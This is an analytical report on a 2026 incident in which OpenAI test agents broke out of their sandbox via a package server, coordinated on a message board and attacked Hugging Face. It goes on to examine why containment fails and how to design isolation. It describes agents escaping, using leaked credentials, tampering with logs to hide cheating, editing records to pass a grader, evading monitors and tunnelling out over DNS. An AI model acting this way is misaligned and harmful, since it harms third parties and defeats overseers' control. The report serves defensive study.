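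Much depended on this one server. On July 9, two agents separately broke out of their containers and took full control of the virtual machines underneath. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory instead.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The rebuild had erased the old message board, but agents started new ones on July 8. The main one opened at about 23:00 UTC, and 53 agents posted 1,188 messages on it within three hours. Wijk and colleagues report that by July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

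OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few percent used the board. About 95 percent of those involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The attack began with weaknesses that other people had left open, and moved on to flaws that the agents found for themselves.

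| Date (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| July 9 | Took over a testing application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online without a login, and used it as a base |
| July 10 | Found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them on the message board |
| July 11 | Uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal passwords and later run the agents' commands |
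| July 12 | Gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers and copied private test data |
| July 13 | Copied private source code, after which Hugging Face shut them out |

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access across several groups in less than 13 hours. They also used exposed logins to enter four accounts on other companies' services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

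Hugging Face's account broadly agrees with OpenAI's. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym.

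The accounts differ on who attacked and why. Hugging Face's summary describes a single agent that wanted to steal the test's solutions. The transcripts show hundreds of cooperating agents, but these shared a base outside OpenAI and so could easily look like one attacker to the victim. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were looking for information about how the test was scored. Their evidence on motive is better because Hugging Face had to infer motive from the agents' actions. OpenAI says the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

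The attack shrank partly by accident. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI still didn't know about the attack at that point.

On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but said it didn't know which model had powered the system. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

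OpenAI linked its agents to the breach at Hugging Face only after the agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. On July 19 its monitoring tool detected unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. Responders found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and contacted the company on July 20 so that it could cancel the logins. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to its own breach. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

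The July 19 alert therefore didn't detect the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in their evidence.

The internal attack also continued for hours after the alert, which came at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of a machine that hosted Artifactory and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

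Agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the cache, and used them to regain administrator access. They didn't need to rediscover the original flaw or exchange messages with the agents that had found it.

### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

Removing the network can make a task impossible without anyone noticing. An author may write and test a task on a connected machine, where a link to a spreadsheet works. The link fails once engineers move the task into an isolated container. The instructions still require the agent to use the spreadsheet, and the grading program still requires an answer that the agent can't produce by any permitted action.

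In training, this wastes computing time and can also teach the agent to break the rules. If every honest attempt scores zero, any attempt that succeeds by cheating stands out, and the training process reinforces it. The agent's most obvious target is whatever it can still contact, which in OpenAI's environment was often Artifactory.

The same thing can happen when a tool is missing rather than a file. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to set a particular time on a post in a local imitation of a social media site, but the site's interface had no way to do this. The agent eventually took full control of its own machine and changed the record directly, and the grading program rewarded it.

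Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible for a different reason. Each task requires the agent to retrieve a flag by exploiting one particular flaw, but some of these flaws can't reveal a flag. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was one of these, because the faulty program discarded the output that the agent was supposed to exploit. Internet access would not have made this task solvable, but agents stuck on such tasks often thought of downloading another version of the software or looking for instructions online, which led them back to Artifactory.

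No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. These tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. ExploitGym estimates that agents can't solve roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks by exploiting the intended flaw, or about 270 to 360 tasks rather than 198. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's grading program accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so an agent could pass some "impossible" tasks by exploiting a different flaw.

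The figures also don't prove that unsolvable tasks alone caused the escape. Agents work longer on tasks they can't finish, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. A hard but solvable task might have had a similar effect if agents had worked on it for several days.

OpenAI could have reduced the pressure by dropping the 198 tasks, but a new ability would show most clearly on a task that no model has solved. It could instead have kept the tasks but given agents less time on them and an accepted way to report that a task seems broken. OpenAI now trains its models to make such reports. This would probably make escape attempts less common, but a model that wrongly believes a task is solvable may still keep trying.

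### A bad sandbox, a new capability or poor supervision

The security researchers Thomas Ptacek and Jake Williams blamed a badly built sandbox that older models could also have escaped. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), the security engineer Horatau similarly calls the incident a "major security operational failure" because every supposedly isolated agent could reach the same component with network access. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that an attacker will eventually break out and plan for it.

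The message board in May required only a shared credential with more permissions than it needed, not a software flaw. Anonymous access was probably on. On July 19, agents took control of the machine that hosted Artifactory through a Linux kernel flaw for which a description and an attack had already been published. A company that runs hostile code should have patched the flaw, or at least kept agents away from any machine that still had it.

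It is harder to tell whether older models could have escaped. They could surely have left notes with a working credential. They might also have managed the May request forgery, since this kind of flaw is common. The June login flaw is a stronger test because neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about it. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack doesn't settle this, because its agents mostly used logins and methods that others had already found. OpenAI could get much better evidence by running older models in a copy of the July environment that has no real internet connection.

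OpenAI accepts that its safeguards fell short but puts more emphasis on what its models can now do. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, which the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the attack implies.

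The number of new flaws is the best evidence for this reading. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the notes for JFrog's corrected version credit OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws. The agents found others in Hugging Face's software. They also got around the July fixes within about a day of the tests restarting, and hundreds of them divided up work without an approved way to communicate. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

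According to JFrog, the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU hours. That would cost $15 million to $36 million at the SoCal Linux Expo talk's price range of $5 to $12 an hour. Few criminal groups could spend that much on one attack, and the incident doesn't show what the same model could do on a small budget.

Many of the agents' methods were ordinary. They used passwords that people had left in public and the Modal customer's application, which accepted commands from anyone. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but its methods were not. This seems right for the attack on Hugging Face as a whole, although it gives too little weight to the discovery of so many unknown flaws in widely used software.

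OpenAI has an interest in attributing the escape to its agents' capability, because that makes the failure look less avoidable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz instead sees a failure of alignment and supervision, and OpenAI's own timeline contains a lot of evidence for his view.

OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the attack. One team saw the message board and the internet access in late May. Responders saw the board again on June 27. On July 5, OpenAI learned that agents had taken over the server, but it says the leaders who were handling that response and deciding whether to restart the tests didn't know about the message board or why it mattered.

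OpenAI also didn't run its best monitoring programs, which read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the staff had one and let the test continue.

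The agents' reasoning supports the alignment part of this reading. Some recognised that Hugging Face was a real company and that attacking it was probably unauthorised. One held back for this reason but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent joined in.

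The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions. In later tests, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Such instructions are easy to add, though they might make a model try less hard and so distort a measurement of its maximum ability. A company could still forbid attacks on outside systems without telling the model to hold back against the target. A prohibition would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the agents had already disregarded ExploitGym's instruction to use only the intended flaw.

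Security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of the lab. His question applies whichever explanation of the incident is right, because OpenAI chose to run the test.

Poor supervision best explains why the problem lasted from May to July. OpenAI could have closed the message board in May, before the model had spent weeks training with access to it, or stopped the test on June 27. The case for blaming the sandbox is strongest when explaining how the agents got out, because a package server with no internet connection would have given them no route to the internet, however many flaws they found in it.

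The capability explanation matters most for the events of July 8. By then OpenAI had found the intrusion, rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential and blocked the known flaw, roughly what a competent security team would do after an ordinary break-in. With better supervision, OpenAI might have caught the agents sooner after they got out again, but Artifactory would still have had its unknown flaws.

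## The argument that flawless containment software cannot be relied on for long

OpenAI's July repairs lasted less than two days because they closed one flaw in a server that had others. Some researchers expect the same of containment software in general, and expect it to fail sooner as models improve. Their argument can be put in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Containment software has exploitable flaws that nobody has found yet.
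2. Models find and exploit such flaws ever more cheaply.
3. Some models will look for them.
4. Repair doesn't keep pace.
5. So safety that rests on the absence of flaws has a limited life.

The argument can hold even if every sandbox is well made, because the same program, with the same flaws, could confine this year's model and fail to confine next year's. The argument needs all four premises. Flaws that no model looks for do no harm, and if people repaired flaws faster than models learned to find them, containment would get safer with time.

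### From boxed oracles to a "losing battle"

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined ways to control an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Much of the early worry was about the guards rather than the software. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and persuaded people playing the guards to let it out, although they had a financial reason to refuse.

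The 2016 paper is mostly about software. It imagines developers training an AGI (artificial general intelligence, here an AI about as capable as a very clever person) to get high scores in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. The AI would treat such a bug as another feature of the game, and using it would raise the score. Another bug, in the program that imitates the game console, could then give the AI control of the server running that program. The AI could do all this just by pursuing points, without wanting to escape.

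Babcock and colleagues inferred that an AI that knows about a test will probably want to pass it, to take control of the test environment, and to find any security flaws that would help. The tests that would show whether testing is safe therefore "are not necessarily safe themselves". For this reason, they call for containers that stay secure even if some components are flawed and the AI inside is much more intelligent than anyone expected.

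A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, gave the clearest early version of the limited-life argument. They searched a public database of known vulnerabilities for common sandboxing and virtual-machine products. Every major product they checked had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested many more remained. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to think the software would ever withstand an intelligence greater than ours. They cited the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who had called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, and they agreed that it is not a long-term solution. They wanted to use containment as a tool for developing AI that wouldn't need containing.

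The argument relied on a superhuman AI, so a company could accept it in 2017 and still regard the problem as remote. But the agents that escaped in July 2026 were not superhuman in general. In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators of the incident, said that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Cotra argued that a company can harden its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motivations as the July agents, they will try their hardest to find holes.

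Cotra argues against relying solely on hardening while models have a motive to cheat on tests. She doesn't call hardening a waste of effort. To remove that motive, she proposes a new science and minimum standards that everyone has to follow.

### An illustrative failure model

A small calculation shows how fast the protection could run out. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a breach is 1 percent in the first month and doubles every six months. If h₀ is the starting monthly rate and d is the doubling time in months, the chance that the containment has held for t months is

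S(t) = exp(−h₀ × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1))

The expression inside the outer brackets adds up the rising monthly rate over the period, and the exponential converts that total into a chance of no breach. With h₀ = 0.01 and d = 6, the constant h₀ × (d ÷ ln 2) is about 0.0866. After 12 months the last factor is 2² − 1 = 3, so the total is about 0.26 and the chance of no breach is e^(−0.26), or about 0.77.

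The table also shows what happens if the company removes some of the flaws at the start, assuming the monthly rate is proportional to the number of flaws.

| Flaws at the start | Held after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Median time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 77% | 27% | 0.4% | 19 months |
| Half | 88% | 52% | 7% | 24.5 months |
| A tenth | 97% | 88% | 58% | 38 months |

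Halving the number of flaws would be a large, expensive job, and it would delay the median failure by only five and a half months, because six months of improvement in the models doubles the monthly failure rate again. The company would have to remove nine in ten flaws to double the median time to failure. Actuaries use the same kind of curve, called Gompertz's law, to model human deaths, where better initial health postpones death but the risk still rises with age.

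This estimate depends almost entirely on how fast the monthly chance of a breach doubles. If that chance stayed at 1 percent, the containment would have a 70 percent chance of lasting three years. If it doubled once a year instead of twice, the containment's chance of lasting that long would be about 30 percent. There is good evidence that models are getting better at breaking software, but a benchmark score can't be converted into a monthly chance of a breach, so these figures shouldn't be used for scheduling.

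### Undiscovered flaws and the cost of finding them

Few people dispute that containment software has undiscovered flaws. The July agents found several in products that many companies rely on, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has found more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the browser component that runs code from web pages. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two others that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system into working attacks, one of which escaped a sandbox.

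How much effort an attack takes depends on two skills, finding a flaw and building an exploit that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined both in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability.

The evidence on building exploits is fairly clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly describes a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

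The evidence on AI's ability to find flaws is easier to misread. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available. But Anthropic's programme for giving defenders the model included up to $100 million in credits, so the increase may reflect spending as much as the model's ability. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

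This doubt about Mythos does little to help a company that relies on a sandbox, because if older and smaller models could already find the flaws, finding them took few resources even earlier than the sceptics of Mythos suppose.

Later results support this argument. On the 20 browser flaws, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as Critical, the first time it has given a model that rating. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the rating at release. OpenAI is judging its own product, but the rating had a downside for the company, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release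 while it strengthened its safeguards.

Other developers are not far behind. In August, OpenAI predicted that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon be roughly as capable as the July agents. News Anyway reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, got around its sandbox's limits on web traffic in tests by the company Frontier Security, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

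### How many models look

Containment can fail even if very few agents look for a way out. If one run in 10,000 does, and a company launches 20,000 runs, the chance that at least one looks is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. If agents can share what they find, as they did in July, one agent's success may be enough to let all of them out.

OpenAI has published a growing list of cases in which its models misbehaved, including six disclosed together in autumn 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that in one of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself hidden notes about concealing errors from users. In another, a model answering a routine question found a programming key online and used it without permission. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI classed two of four further cases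 as critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

These cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Hiding a mistake from a user is dishonest, but it isn't a search for security flaws. The unauthorised use of a key comes closer, as do two cases in which agents improvised ways to communicate. OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual instances and don't show how often its models misbehave, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The cases show that some models go beyond their limits, which is enough for the argument, but they can't provide a rate for the calculation above.

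The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more reassuring. It lists 25 incidents in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25. The July agents fit this pattern. OpenAI found that some had tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. Those agents wrote about this openly in their reasoning, and their attempts to alter their records of tool use did not affect the logs that graders and monitors read. A company that monitors its agents may therefore get some warning before a breach, but the warning will help only if somebody acts on it.

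### Whether repair keeps pace

Someone has to check and fix every flaw that a model finds, so the rise in published vulnerabilities means much more work. A model can write reports far faster than a few volunteers can check them, write fixes and make sure the fixes break nothing else. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos become widely available, people will have to patch software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

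Choosing which flaws to repair first is also harder. According to Epoch AI, the internet company Cloudflare noted that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, so a team that fixes only the severe ones may leave a way in. A repair also doesn't protect a machine until someone installs it. In July, OpenAI's agents took over one machine through a Linux flaw that was already public.

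These are signs of strain, but none of them measures how fast repairs are made, so there is less evidence for the fourth premise than for the second.

An AI company needs fixes only for the programs its sandboxes can reach, and it decides how many of those there are. Keeping up will be hard if an environment depends on a large commercial package server, a container system and a web cache, but if it depends on a few hundred lines of relay code, the company could realistically check and fix everything itself. So the claim that repair can't keep pace is the most doubtful of the four premises, and a company can do a lot to make it false.

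### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use AI to find flaws too, and in some ways they have an advantage. They can read the source code, search for as long as they like and fix flaws before any agent runs. A program also has a finite number of flaws, so each fix leaves fewer to find.

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations made a general version of this argument in an open letter, described in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. They wrote that organisations have a "defenders' window", which may last only months, to fix their weaknesses using AI. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said leading models did the equivalent of a year of its penetration testing in under three weeks.

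The best evidence that flaws run out comes from curl, a code library for transferring data. It is among the most heavily audited software in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. The model Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

The failure model can include this kind of repair. Suppose again that the monthly rate starts at 1 percent and that better models would double it every six months, but that defenders keep reducing the number of flaws.

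| How often repairs halve the flaws | Held after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 77% | 27% | 0.4% |
| Every 12 months | 84% | 59% | 30% |
| Every 6 months | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| Every 3 months | 94% | 92% | 92% |

In the last row, the monthly rate falls so quickly that the containment has about a 92 percent chance of never failing. The limited-life argument is therefore wrong wherever defenders repair flaws faster than attackers find them.

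Flaws run out only in code that stops changing, and a research environment's package server receives regular updates that bring new ones. An agent needs only one usable flaw, so the defenders have to find them all. The model under test is often the most capable one the company has, so the older models that searched the sandbox for flaws may have missed some that the new one will find. The company could have the new model do the search, but it would then have to confine that model during the search, which is the difficulty that Babcock and colleagues described in 2016.

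Small programs that rarely change avoid most of these problems. The defenders' argument is a good reason to build containment from such programs, but it gives little support for trusting a large program, even one that has been thoroughly searched for flaws.

### Formal proof

Searching a program for flaws can never show that none remain. Formal verification can, within limits. Engineers specify precisely what the program must or must not do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code meets that specification, and a computer checks every step. A valid proof holds against any attacker, however intelligent, so it will still hold as models improve.

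The usual objection to proving software correct has been the labor involved. Engineers took 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel. Models that can write such proofs should reduce that labor, and a company wouldn't have to trust the model, because a separate program checks the proof. If proofs become easy enough to produce, a company could demand them for every program on the boundary of its sandboxes.

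A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. For example, a proof that no input can make a package server corrupt its own memory would rule out a whole class of attack. But it wouldn't have prevented the request forgery that OpenAI's agents used, in which a server with intact memory sends a request it shouldn't. To rule that out, someone would have to specify which requests the server may send and then prove that it sends no others.

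Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware. The 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues gives the example of RowHammer, an attack in which a program corrupts data in a computer's memory chips by accessing them in certain patterns. Code in a memory-safe language can do this without breaking the language's rules. The 2017 paper adds that the software controlling graphics processors is very complicated and needs low-level access to the machine, which makes it especially hard to verify.

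A proof that covers only some kinds of flaw affects the failure model in the same way as any other repair. Eliminating nine-tenths of the flaws moves the median to 38 months. A proof that covers everything a sandbox can reach would do far more, because the remaining risk would come from wrong assumptions and later changes to the code. The safety claim would still need renewing when someone changed the system, but not just because there was a new model. Such a proof is the most serious challenge to the limited-life argument, though it is far easier to apply to a small program than to anything as large as a commercial package server.

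### Models that would not try

A model with good values would stay in a sandbox even if it could escape. OpenAI has some evidence that training can produce this behavior. It built "honeypot" tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never tried, despite being the more capable hacker.

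In the failure model, fewer attempts have the same effect as fewer flaws. If a company makes attempts 100 times rarer, the median time to failure rises from 19 months to 58, a much larger gain than most repairs could achieve. If alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions) improved as quickly as hacking ability, the monthly rate wouldn't rise. These results also support Cotra's emphasis on motivation.

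Companies use sandboxes largely because they don't yet know what a model will do. The research model behind most of the July attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Training also produces many intermediate versions, and a company has to run each one before anyone has tested its behaviour.

A clean result in a honeypot test is also limited evidence, because a model that recognises the test may not show the same restraint in real conditions. According to News Anyway's account of Astra's system card, Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI calls alignment training "one layer of safety". Martin reports that the company has also said it doesn't believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed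 for much longer.

### Misconfiguration

Most known breaches didn't require an undiscovered flaw. Anthropic's models reached real companies because someone had left a connection open, and Meta also blamed a misconfiguration. A company with a limited budget might reasonably decide to check its settings and stop worrying about undiscovered flaws.

This is good advice about what to do first, but it relies too much on the past as an argument that software flaws will remain a minor cause. Suppose wrong settings have a steady 2 percent chance each month of opening a way out, while the chance from software flaws starts at 1 percent a month and doubles every six months. Settings would be the likelier cause of a breach for the first six months, and flaws would be likelier after that. A list of incidents from those first six months would consist mostly of misconfigurations and would be a poor guide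 to the following year.

The steady 2 percent is probably too optimistic as well. OpenAI's technical report says that groups of agents can find gaps and misconfigurations with the speed and thoroughness of a machine. Thousands of agents that each try every address they can reach may find an open port that a human intruder would have overlooked. Better models therefore make old configuration errors more dangerous, as they do old software flaws.

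One advantage of configuration is that a company can check all of it before each run with little effort. But the result soon goes out of date. According to OpenAI's report, several unrelated changes made over days or weeks can combine to open a gap that nobody involved intended.

### An expiry date and a test that renews it

Imperfect containment is still useful. On the illustrative figures, a sandbox has a 77 percent chance of holding for a year, so researchers could probably study a dangerous model safely for that long. Babcock and colleagues wanted to use containment in this way. Other layers of defence may also stop an agent that gets through the first.

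A company's claim that an environment is secure therefore has no fixed meaning when the attacker keeps improving. To make a usable claim, the company would have to state which model the environment can confine, with which tools, on which versions of the software and until what date. It would also have to name the test that the environment must pass before anyone extends the date.

In the failure model, the claim's expiry date depends on the risk a company will accept. The claim expires after about four months if the company tolerates a 5 percent chance of a breach, and in less than one month if it tolerates only 1 percent. A company that confirms after four months that nothing has escaped can't renew the claim for another four, because the monthly breach rate has risen. Without repairs, the next period at 5 percent is about 2.7 months, and the one after that is about 2.1.

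Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on a single assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the July test. He argued in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that a long-running task can acquire new capabilities and create new risks as it proceeds, and that each change should prompt a new review of what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue. By the same reasoning, a new model or a new version of the package server should immediately void any earlier claim about the containment software.

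The renewal test has to be demanding, and running many agents and counting escapes is not enough. When n independent runs produce no escape, the highest plausible chance of an escape per run is about 3/n, by a standard rule of thumb. A company that plans 10,000 runs and wants at most a 1 percent chance of any escape needs the chance per run to be no more than about one in a million. Showing that would take about 3 million runs without an escape.

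The company learns more from a directed attack for the same money. It can give its strongest model the source code, an instruction to break out, and a larger budget than the confined agents will have. To keep the attacking model from doing real damage, it can run the test on a copy of the environment that has no physical connection to anything else. OpenAI now plans to have its own agents attack its research environments continuously.

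Two separate searches would also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, of which 24 were already on the first list. The second search found 24 of the first 40, or 60 percent. If its 30 flaws are also 60 percent of all flaws, there are about 50 in total. Together the searches found 46, so about four remain. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. The method assumes that the searches are independent, but two models with similar training probably find the same flaws, so the number remaining is likely to be higher than four.

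Someone other than the developer should check the result, since the developer wants to resume work. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, recommends that governments require safety cases for high-stakes deployments and support independent verification. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The proposal concerns deployment, but the same requirement could apply to dangerous internal tests.

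In July, before restarting its tests, OpenAI could have spent two or three days using the same research model to attack a disconnected copy of its rebuilt package server. OpenAI would probably have found the remaining way out before any agent could use that route to reach Hugging Face.

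## Isolation that survives the failure of one component

Engineers can't know which program in a research environment contains the next flaw, but they can limit what an agent gains by exploiting it. For each program, they can assume that an agent has taken full control of it and work out what the agent could then reach. In July 2026, for example, an agent that took over OpenAI's package cache gained a route to the internet.

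Physical barriers best preserve isolation when one component fails because they don't depend on software to enforce them. Software barriers and procedures that rely on staff are much more useful when another safeguard still works after they fail.

### Disconnected rooms and one-way links

The strongest option is a room of computers with no connection to anything outside. Even if an agent broke out of its sandbox and took over the host, then every other machine in the room, it would still have no network path to another organisation. Someone could still carry out a disk with the agent's code on it, or a nearby receiver could pick up a radio or sound signal. A company can reduce both risks by banning phones, keeping used disks in the room, and letting results out only as a short report that a person has read.

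OpenAI has applied a similar idea, though not necessarily with a physical gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, the company's attacking agents worked on isolated copies of its research infrastructure last autumn. The agents had the source code and notes on possible weaknesses, so a successful attack on the real environment could have done serious damage.

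One-way links save staff from carrying disks. An inward link can deliver tasks, packages and new weights, and an agent can't send anything back through it, whatever it does to the software at either end. An outward link can carry logs to the people monitoring the test, but an agent that controls the logging program can use the link to send out any other data.

Installing one link in each direction can undo the benefit. If the machine that receives the logs can pass data to the machine that sends in packages, the two links form a loop. An agent could then send a request out through one link and get the answer back through the other, even if both devices work correctly. The company can avoid this by storing the logs on a machine with no other connections. It could also install only the inward link, but someone would then have to monitor the test from inside the room.

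### Frozen package snapshots

A snapshot of packages and container images needs no outside connection. If its storage is also read-only, agents can't leave messages in it or tamper with its files.

OpenAI's technical report describes tampering in July, when an agent got Artifactory to fetch an image the agents had published outside the environment and store it under the name of a trusted image for the CyberGym test. If OpenAI had then started a container using that image name, the agents' code would have run inside it. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

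A snapshot would have blocked the attack because the server could not have fetched the outside image. Checksums would have been a separate defence. Staff can record each image's checksum when they build the snapshot, and the host can refuse to start an image that doesn't match. The list has to be stored where agents can't change it, since an agent that could change both the image and the list would get past the check.

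Freezing the copy also preserves any malicious package or unpatched flaw in it. Staff can limit this by building a new snapshot every week, testing it on disposable machines and then replacing the old one completely. A researcher may have to wait several days for a package that isn't in the snapshot, which is probably the main drawback for tasks that can be planned in advance.

### Virtual machines, network barriers and credentials

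If each sandbox runs in a virtual machine, an agent that defeats the sandbox's kernel still needs another flaw to reach the host. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scoring system that grades such defences from 0 to 4. A restriction that code can ignore scores 1, a software barrier that an operator could reconfigure scores 2, and a restriction that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. A design scores 4 if it leaves the protected resource out of the sandbox, for example by giving the sandbox no network device.

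The article rates OpenAI's July network boundary 2 on the scale, which seems fair for a barrier with a proxy as its official exit. Its rating of 4 for virtual machines is generous, because OpenAI's attacking agents escaped from them by combining several flaws, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. A virtual machine depends on a hypervisor that may have exploitable bugs, a risk that leaving out the network device avoids.

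An agent that reaches the host should still face a network barrier that the host can't change. During the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems, agents gained administrator control of the service that managed its containers. They then used stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines, potentially exposing a small part of OpenAI's infrastructure. The agents had changed the network boundary instead of breaking through it, so a stronger firewall under the same administrator might not have helped.

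Two barriers also protect against ordinary mistakes, such as the DNS error behind OpenAI's September 20 incident. A model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful and the network blocked its attempts to contact search engines, but the model found that the environment's name server forwarded lookups to the outside. It used these lookups to send at least 20 queries to a public chatbot, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

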